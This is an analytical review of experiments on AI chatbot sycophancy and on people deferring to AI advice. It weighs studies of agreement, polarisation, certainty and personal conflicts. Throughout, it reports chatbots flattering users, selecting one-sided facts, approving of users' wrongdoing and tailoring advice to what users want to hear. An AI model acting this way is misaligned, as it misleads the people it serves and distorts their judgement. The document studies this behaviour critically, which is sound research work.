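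They also report that the effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. This does not show that the effect exists in every group. On the moral tasks alone, the estimated reduction was 0.07, which is compatible with no effect.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement. In the sand task, the right answer is 60 pounds, so people who start on either side should converge on it, and the fall in errors suggests that participants in such tasks did move towards the right answers. The dictator game has no right amount to send, so a generous person who sends 11 cents less after a chat may have thought of something important, or may just have become less generous. For most of the tasks, then, the result is good evidence that ordinary chatbots did not drive people to extremes, but much weaker evidence that they improved anyone's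 judgement.

The result surprised researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 of them, from fields including economics, psychology and computer science, and asked for forecasts. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82% expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart, and only 10% expected it to narrow the gap by at least as much as it did. These forecasts answer the objection that nobody would have expected sycophancy to do harm in such mundane tasks, though they don't make the result more reliable.

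### Why a few objections might outweigh more numerous compliments

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest several reasons why the chatbot's opposing points could influence people more than its supporting ones. People have often already thought of the reasons for their own leaning, so a reason against it is more likely to be new to them. Mild flattery may also make them more willing to listen to an objection. Finally, they may discount the chatbot's agreement because they know that chatbots flatter, as an employer discounts top grades from a college where everyone gets an A.

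This discounting could have a large effect. Someone who knew how Chandra and colleagues' truthful sycophant chose its facts would give one opposing fact about as much weight as three supporting ones. The baseline chatbot in the experiment raised fewer than two supporting points for each opposing one. If people discounted its supporting points to the same degree, and its points were about as informative as the sycophant's facts, they would on balance have moved away from their initial leaning.

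Some evidence counts against this explanation. The baseline chat narrowed the gap between choices about as much for participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI as it did for the others. If the explanation were right, those participants should have discounted the chatbot's agreement more.

The evidence that people learned something from the chats is better. Errors fell, and the share of supporting points in a chat predicted people's choices better than how agreeable or flattering the chatbot sounded. This fits Batista and Griffiths's claim that sycophancy misleads people mainly through the selection of evidence. The baseline chat also seemed to have more effect on people who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, as one would expect if it explained the task to them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

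Conlon and Schwardmann can rule out some other explanations. If obvious flattery had backfired by making people suspicious enough to reconsider, as about 10% of the surveyed experts had predicted, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite. Extra time to think cannot explain the whole effect, because chats with both versions lasted three minutes on average and only the baseline chats narrowed the gap significantly. Random changes of mind would also narrow the gap, but they should have increased errors, which instead fell. The baseline chatbot's effect was similar from the first task to the last, so it did not merely seem critical after people had met the more flattering one.

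None of the chatbots was neutral, so the main comparison measures the effect of a mildly sycophantic chatbot compared with no chatbot. Comparing the baseline chatbot with the more sycophantic one is a better test of sycophancy itself, and people with opposite leanings ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the more sycophantic chat. Conlon and Schwardmann's result supports part of the view they oppose, because sycophancy did push people towards their first leaning.

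It may have reduced the benefit of the baseline chat too. Across tasks and chatbots, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of supporting points was associated with the gap narrowing by about 0.011 standard deviations less. If that pattern continued down to an even balance, a neutral chatbot would narrow the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is a rough extrapolation, since the tasks differ in other ways and nobody tested a neutral chatbot.

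### Certainty without a matching gain in accuracy

For tasks without a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann treat the rise in certainty as a sign that the baseline chat helped people decide well. After each choice, they asked people how sure they were that their best option lay within a narrow range around the one they had chosen. But people should become surer whether they have learned something useful or have only been told that they are right.

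The more sycophantic chat is a good test of this reading. Conlon and Schwardmann mention in a footnote that it raised people's certainty more than the baseline chat did but reduced their errors less. People also rated it as slightly less useful. This suggests that certainty is not a good measure of how much people learned.

The evidence for the extra certainty is stronger than the evidence for the difference in errors. The extra certainty is well established in the 23 tasks without a correct answer (a rise of 0.20 against 0.13, p = 0.001), where nobody can check whether it was justified. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, certainty rose by almost the same amount after both chats. Without adjustment, errors in those seven tasks fell by 0.10 after the more sycophantic chat and 0.12 after the baseline one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). After adjustment for differences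 between people and tasks, the figures were 0.04 and 0.12, but the difference was still only suggestive (p = 0.09).

With that adjustment, the more sycophantic chat made people 0.17 standard deviations more certain in tasks with a correct answer, while its effect on their errors was indistinguishable from zero. Critics of sycophancy worry about this pattern, but it depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted fall in errors was significant. The experiment also measured certainty and error on separate scales, so it can't show whether the chat made people overconfident or corrected earlier underconfidence.

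The evidence is stronger for people's confidence in their first leaning. The more sycophantic chat left the gap in choices about the same as with no chat, but it widened the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations, a result that barely changed with adjustment. Someone who leaned towards savings would have invested about as much in the fund as she would have alone, but felt surer that savings was the right choice. However, the chatbot had explicit instructions to make people feel confident, so this effect is not surprising.

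### Whether people want more flattery

Chatbots outside the experiment might be more sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, or might become so if users prefer flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more supporting than opposing points. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

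That comparison covers only the first reply to a message, so it would not detect a chatbot that raises an objection and then drops it when the user complains. In about a quarter of cases, Claude found no relevant point on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted those cases as evenly balanced. This probably makes some models look more balanced than they are.

Extra flattery did not seem to make the chatbot more attractive to participants. The differences in their responses were tiny. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again after a chat, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a difference that was only marginally significant.

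Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), where people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic AI became keener to use it again. But they compared this AI with one instructed not to be sycophantic, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of sycophancy with a larger one. People may like some agreement without wanting more than current chatbots provide. They may also want agreement more when asking about a quarrel with a friend than when estimating a tax bill.

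Frequent AI users did not seem especially vulnerable in this experiment. The baseline chat narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26) than among those who used it less (0.10). It was also no less effective in the tasks where people said they wanted to talk to a chatbot. They wanted a chatbot more often for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often for moral tasks.

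### Short chats about a few dollars

The conversations were shorter than the ones that cause most concern. They lasted at most four minutes, with four or five short replies from the chatbot. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a user needed at least 12 replies to become 99% confident of a falsehood, so this experiment could hardly have produced a spiral even if people had trusted everything they read. The researchers also supplied an opening message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, and only 14% of people edited it. A person who writes her own message may leave out facts that count against her, and the chatbot then cannot raise objections that depend on them.

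Few participants had much personal stake in their answer about a bucket of sand. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, and they cite work by Rathje and colleagues on politics and by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts. Chatbots may also be more sycophantic on such subjects. An Anthropic analysis quoted by Willison (2026) found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. None of the 30 tasks covers relationships or spirituality.

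Later work hasn't settled how far the result extends. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which sycophantic replies significantly shifted people's choices. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings, since their more sycophantic chatbot also shifted choices relative to the baseline.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a larger sum. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged anyone outright. Average donations were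 £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. The amounts it suggested to participants, however, averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. They conclude that the model adapted to the user's perspective. Its advice therefore reflected little of its own very different answer, which is less hopeful than the idea of an agreeable adviser who still raises neglected points. But with only about 150 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People in the group without advice also never stated a first leaning, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice brings opposite leanings closer together than no advice does.

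Both experiments measured what people chose, but neither tested whether they looked for contrary evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot gave people some contrary evidence without their having to search for it. That may be enough to improve a quick decision, but the chat could still leave people less inclined to check another source afterwards. The gain in accuracy also came from tasks where a chatbot could often work out the right answer. People who just copied its arithmetic would also have made smaller errors, but copying would have hurt them whenever the chatbot was wrong.

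## The view that deferring to any answer does the harm

Some researchers think that an AI can weaken people's judgement even without agreeing with them. They argue that a fluent answer is enough, because people adopt it in place of their own judgement, stop thinking about the question and feel surer than before. Psychologists have studied a version of this since the 1990s as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated aids.

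In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. The furniture manager is offloading if she has a tool add up ten years of rent and then decides for herself whether the warehouse is worth it. She has surrendered if she asks the tool whether to sign the lease and signs because it says yes. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice when the tool is better than she is. But her decision is then only as good as the tool's answer, and she may not notice when that answer is bad.

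### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

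In the first of five experiments, with 314 people, those without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using prerecorded wrong answers instead of the live model. This time the figures were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

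The other three experiments, with 812, 843 and 853 people, tested whether money would make participants more careful. Some earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The rest had no money at stake.

| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers withheld** | | | | |
| Stakes explained once | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
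| Reminder with every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Reminders, and AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Stakes explained once | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminders, and AI advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only the experiment that explained the stakes a single time measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI reported an average confidence of 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI reported an average of 76 and got 10% right.

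When money was at stake, people asked for advice on fewer of the six questions. The average fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in the experiment that explained the stakes once, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the one that repeated them with every question. People with AI also gave more correct answers when money was at stake, but they still scored 11 to 16 percentage points lower than people without AI. In the first experiment, the average person without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and the average person with AI about 38 cents.

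Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people believed the AI. Under the payment rule, answering pays off on average only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense given their confidence, and their threshold may not have changed. Some of the fall in withheld answers may also reflect effort, since the researchers counted blanks and random typing as withheld answers, and a participant earning £0.30 for the study could copy the AI's answer almost as easily as leave a blank.

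Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly to the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing the advice was unreliable. The researchers report that three leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) frequently answered five of the six questions correctly, and participants never learned which model they were using. Someone used to good answers from a chatbot could reasonably have expected one here. The experiments show that people don't detect a bad answer on an unfamiliar subject, but they don't show that people trust AI more than its usual record deserves. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

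### Cognitive surrender on trick questions

Shaw and Nave used questions that suggest a wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Counting all questions, whether or not they consulted it, those with access got 71% right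 when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Part of that rise was justified, because people with the chatbot got about 51% of questions right, 5 points more than people without it, assuming about half of the questions came with correct advice. Overconfidence therefore grew from about 20 points to about 26, a much smaller change than in the film experiments. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers, which is more worrying.

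Another experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them a 30-second limit. The limit reduced accuracy, but people still did much better with correct advice than with wrong advice. A third, with 450 people, combined payment for correct answers with immediate feedback after each answer. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But accuracy without the chatbot also rose, from 42% to 64%, while accuracy with wrong advice rose from 31% to 46%. Participants became more careful in general, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 without the incentives. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so it is unclear how much either would have helped alone.

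People may also mistake the AI's competence for their own. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that self-confidence rose more among people randomly given AI advice than among those given none. A quarter of the plans people submitted after advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's output. Confidence in a copied plan may be justified if the plan is good, but it is weak evidence of what the person could do without the AI.

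### Recruiters with a better AI

Deference might also make people pay less attention. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions for this reason. Suppose a recruiter gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.2 points if she checks carefully, which always gives her the right answer. Checking then earns her 0.8 points. If an AI leaves her 75% sure about a candidate, following it earns her only 0.75 points on average, so she checks and is always right. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, following it earns her 0.85 points on average, so she stops checking and is wrong 15% of the time. She is better off, but her employer gets worse decisions.

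Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, whom he paid their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so there was a correct decision for each. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an almost perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The main results come from the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

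Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the 75% AI, 19 seconds with the 85% AI, and 20 seconds with no AI. The better AI therefore did not make them noticeably less attentive than they would have been alone. The worse AI slowed them down, perhaps because they spent time working out whether to believe it. The other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the groups.

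Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the 85% AI and about 75.4% with the 75% AI. The difference between the two AI groups was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also included recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Dell'Acqua's own institution, presents these results as clear and striking, which the accuracy figures don't support.

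*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. They lost about 10 percentage points by deferring too little. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that checking always gives the right answer, but real recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so paying more attention could help them much less than the model implies. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have affected how closely recruiters looked.

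None of these AIs knew the recruiter's opinion before making a recommendation, so none could have been sycophantic. The experiment shows that people's expectations of an AI's performance can change how long they spend on a decision. It offers much weaker evidence that deferring to a good AI makes their decisions worse.

### When wrong advice contradicts the user

If deferring to any answer causes the harm, wrong advice should do as much damage when it contradicts what people already think as when it agrees with them. If agreement causes the harm, wrong advice that contradicts their view should do less damage, because it gives them a reason to reconsider.

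Counting errors would not be a fair test of this view. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 50 are right. Wrong advice contradicts those 50 and can turn their right answers into wrong ones. It agrees with the other 50, who are already wrong, so it can at most stop them from correcting themselves. Contradiction could therefore produce more new errors even if agreement had a stronger effect on confidence and willingness to check.

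A fairer experiment would use questions with several wrong answers and record people's answers before they see any advice. It would then show those who answered wrongly the same answer from the AI, a different wrong answer, or no answer. If deference is the cause, people should be equally sure and equally unlikely to check after either wrong answer, but if agreement is the cause, those who see their own answer repeated should be surer and check less. No study seems to have made this comparison.

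The film experiments provide indirect evidence that wrong advice does harm even when it doesn't agree with what people already think. With no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available, so about two thirds of the people who would have been right on a question ended up wrong. The AI can't have misled them by agreeing with a right answer. However, participants answered only once, after any advice, so some may have abandoned a right answer they had in mind, while others may have asked the AI before thinking about the question.

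Shaw and Nave's results are harder to assign to either cause. Their chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so it probably often matched what people already thought. A participant who thought of 10 cents, asked the chatbot and got "10 cents" back would count as having surrendered, although the chatbot had only agreed with her. The correct answer would have contradicted her, yet people followed correct answers even more often than wrong ones. They seem quite willing to give up a first guess, at least when the explanation they read is sound.

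*What's the Difference?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In this experiment on self-diagnosis, the same people received both confirmation and contradiction from an AI. After contradiction, they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 148 trials and kept their own in 176. When they switched, they were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (by 0.24 points), as one would expect if people defer to any answer. But their confidence fell by 0.36 points when they kept their own diagnosis, which deference doesn't explain. The paper concludes that people's reactions reflect both automation bias and a bias towards confirmation. These figures can't show which kind of advice does more harm, because that depends on which diagnoses were right.

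Other experiments also suggest that whether an AI's answer raises confidence depends on its content. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident after advice from a unanimous panel of AIs and less confident when the panel was divided. Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots were equally fluent, but the more sycophantic one left people more confident in their initial leaning. Deference may therefore mainly affect which answer people give, while agreement may affect how sure they are of an answer they already had.

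## Does agreement make people more certain and more extreme?

A conversation can make a person's attitude more extreme, meaning further from the neutral middle of a scale, and can make the person more certain of it. One can happen without the other, since someone can become very sure of a moderate view. Models by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues predict that an agreeing chatbot will make users more certain and push them further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people more certain but brought their choices closer together. Experiments on politics and personal quarrels seem to contradict this finding, but they made different comparisons.

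### Conversations about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their view, both before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o.

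The researchers divided these people among four versions of the chatbot. They instructed the sycophantic version to validate and affirm the person's perspective, and the disagreeable version to question it and open the person up to other views. An unprompted version discussed gun control without special instructions, and a control version discussed owning dogs and cats instead. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used the same four versions with GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

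The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and, according to the paper's abstract, lowered certainty. These changes are small, although they followed a single brief conversation.

Both figures for extremity probably use the control group as the comparison. If so, people who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than those who used the disagreeable one, and nearly half of that gap came from disagreement making people more moderate.

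The unprompted chatbot is the closest of the four to what most people use. Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would make attitudes more extreme, but Iyer reports no significant increase. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe standard models as having no effect. The experiments could have missed a small effect, because each group in the first one had only about 270 people and even the openly sycophantic chatbot changed extremity by less than 3 points. They therefore give little reason to think that ordinary chatbots make people's political attitudes more extreme, though they don't prove that there is no effect.

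Despite the word "overconfidence" in the paper's title, the rise in certainty does not show worse calibration, because there is no right answer on gun control to check a person's certainty against. Rathje and colleagues did find that sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is closer to overplacement (overrating oneself relative to others).

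Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect when they compared sycophantic with neutral AI over three weeks. Their participants showed a slight tendency to rate themselves more favourably than specific people in their lives, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The boost that Rathje and colleagues found may fade, or depend on the topic or the comparison group.

### One-sided facts or validation

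A sycophantic chatbot can support a political view by giving facts in its favour or by approving of the person who holds it. Rathje and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of support in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). They tested sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, each with and without facts. For a supporter of gun control, a sycophantic chatbot with facts might cite research in favour of background checks, while one without facts might only tell her that her concern was reasonable.

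When the chatbots gave facts, people who used the sycophantic version ended up more extreme than people who used the disagreeable one. Rathje and colleagues found no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but they conclude that the one-sided choice of facts is what drives extremity and certainty.

Batista and Griffiths's number game and Conlon and Schwardmann's chats also suggested that selective support matters more than compliments, so three quite different experiments support this conclusion.

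The third experiment is less conclusive about validation than about facts, however. It compared facts on the person's side with facts on the other side, so some of the difference probably came from opposing facts making people more moderate. The lack of a difference without facts is also only weak evidence that validation has no effect, because the 1,183 participants were split into at least four groups, with fewer than 300 in each, and effects of 2 or 3 points are hard to detect in groups of that size.

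Validation may also matter more when the question is about the person asking it. An AI can call someone's views on immigration thoughtful without saying they are right, but if she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her brother, approving of her behaviour tells her that she wasn't.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues studied questions of this second kind. They first audited 11 now-outdated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. For each model, they took the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that approved.

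They used three sets of messages:

- **Requests for advice.** On 3,027 general questions, human advisers approved of the user's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues give the models' average as 48% higher. Their chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so this is probably a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.
- **Personal conflicts.** The researchers took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had decided that the writer was. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.
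- **Harmful actions.** For 6,560 statements about actions such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models' approval rate was 47%.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit posts, whose writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the writer that he had done nothing wrong, called his intention to clean up commendable and faulted the park for not providing bins.

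These rates leave out replies that did not take a side. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions produced an explicit verdict, less than a third of each set. A model that usually discussed both sides but approved whenever it gave a verdict would score 100%.

The human rate for the conflict posts is 0% because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the community had condemned. A model could therefore differ from the human verdict only by being too lenient. To judge how informative a model's approval is, readers would also need to know how often it approves of people who behaved well. If a model approved of 51% of the condemned writers and 95% of the others, its approval would be weak evidence that a writer had behaved well, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2.

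### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such approval. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. The community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants, who did not know about either judgement, read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an approving or disapproving AI for eight rounds.

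Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after the sycophantic AI minus the average after the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
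| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are large for such brief exchanges. In the live chat, people were 25% more convinced that they were in the right after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the disapproving one. That implies average ratings of about 5.2 and 4.2, with the lower one close to the middle of the scale. Effects were smaller there than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own conflicts.

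Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Cheng and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

Neither a warm style nor being told that the reply came from a person significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The content of the replies seems to have mattered more. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments. In the experiment that varied the stated source, the effect of sycophancy was larger among people who considered the adviser more objective, as the February models would predict.

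Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI and no neutral AI. They explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore measure the gap between people who received approval and people who received disapproval, but not how much each kind of reply contributed to it. If people would have rated themselves at 5 without any AI, the disapproving AI caused most of the gap in the live chat, but if they would have rated themselves at 4.2, the sycophantic AI caused all of it.

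It is also unclear whose judgement was better after the live chats. In the imagined disputes, the disapproving reply matched the community's verdict, so people who followed it probably came closer to a fair view. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the researchers assigned approval and disapproval at random, so neither AI's verdict depended on what had happened. Either AI could therefore have misled people, by making them feel justified when they had behaved badly or guilty when they had behaved reasonably.

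A later experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the *Science* paper, partly fills in the missing comparison. In it, 1,099 people each had one conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI about a conflict with another person. In their main experiments, the researchers used a second AI step to remove any leftover approval from the neutral replies, which may reduce the problem that Cheng and colleagues ran into. The sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that disapproval accounts for some of the effect in the *Science* experiments. But blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the result doesn't show how much.

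### Three weeks of personal advice

The longest experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, lasted three weeks. Participants who used an AI had 12 conversations with it, each at least seven turns long. They chose their topics from 16 prompts about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical approval of such decisions could do real harm.

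Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly from week to week, though it should have risen if the effect of agreement builds over time. Intellectual humility differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between people who used the sycophantic AI and those who used the neutral one. But people who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, so agreement may affect what people do even when it doesn't change how certain they say they are.

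The clearest effects were on relationships. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent as much time with others as before, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. These results describe how people feel about their advisers and don't directly test whether the advice made anyone's judgement worse.

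The study was also a weak test of the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, because participants moved between topics and the AI probably rarely supported the same belief many times. The researchers also cleared the chat history after every conversation. People without AI answered surveys only at the start and end, so that group has no ratings to match the certainty ratings that AI users gave after each conversation.

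Researchers at MIT and Penn State studied how personalisation affects chatbots over long conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), which included user ratings of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1-mini. Personalisation often made models more agreeable or more likely to mirror the user's point of view, according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. Penn State adds that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer them accurately from the conversation.

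In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Penn State similarly expects the brief conversations in the *Science* experiments to understate the problem, because sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. But her evidence is about the model's replies. No experiment seems to have tracked people's certainty about one belief over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that remembers it.

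### How agreement can polarise while AI advice does not

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| | Comparison group | How the researchers made the AI sycophantic | Main outcomes | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets; disagreeable AI; unprompted AI in two experiments | Instructions to validate and affirm the user's view | Attitudes and certainty | Political issues |
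| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving AI only | Replies that approve of the user's actions, about as often as leading models do in the live chat | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Personal conflicts |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral AI; challenging AI; no AI for some outcomes | Instructions to agree with and support the user's views | Certainty, self-ratings, relationships | Personal dilemmas |
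| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | No special push in the baseline; instructions to build confidence in the stronger version | Choices, often with money at stake | 30 economic and social decisions |

Much of the difference between these findings comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that the information in an ordinary chatbot's reply moves people 3 points towards the middle and its agreeable slant moves them 2 points away from it. The ordinary chatbot then makes people 1 point less extreme than no chat would. If instructions to be more sycophantic raise the slant's effect to 5 points, the chatbot makes people 2 points more extreme than no chat would. A study comparing the two chatbots would correctly find that added sycophancy polarises people, while a study comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chat would correctly find that AI advice brings them closer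 together.

Neither of the chatbots without extra instructions made people more extreme. The one on politics had no significant effect, and Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings. In both cases, people ended up further towards their own side when researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't contradict the reduced polarisation, because they didn't measure what people would have thought without an AI.

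The findings still differ somewhat after allowing for this. A chat about pets is a reasonable stand-in for no chat, yet the sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes more extreme, while Conlon and Schwardmann's stronger version barely changed people's choices. This may be partly because the stronger version still gave some opposing points. The result also depends on what is measured. The stronger version did make people more confident in their first leaning, an effect that an experiment measuring only choices would have missed.

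Even people's attitudes don't always change when an AI agrees with them. In an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026), which Conlon and Schwardmann describe, people discussed self-driving cars with an AI. Agreement without flattery increased their trust in the AI, but their attitudes to the cars barely changed.

The kind of question probably matters as well. An ordinary chatbot can bring people's views closer together when it has information they lack. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports an argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times* that chatbots steer users towards mainstream and expert opinion because customers want accurate information and AI companies are held responsible for errors, whereas social media rewards whatever gets attention. This is plausible for questions about investing or tax.

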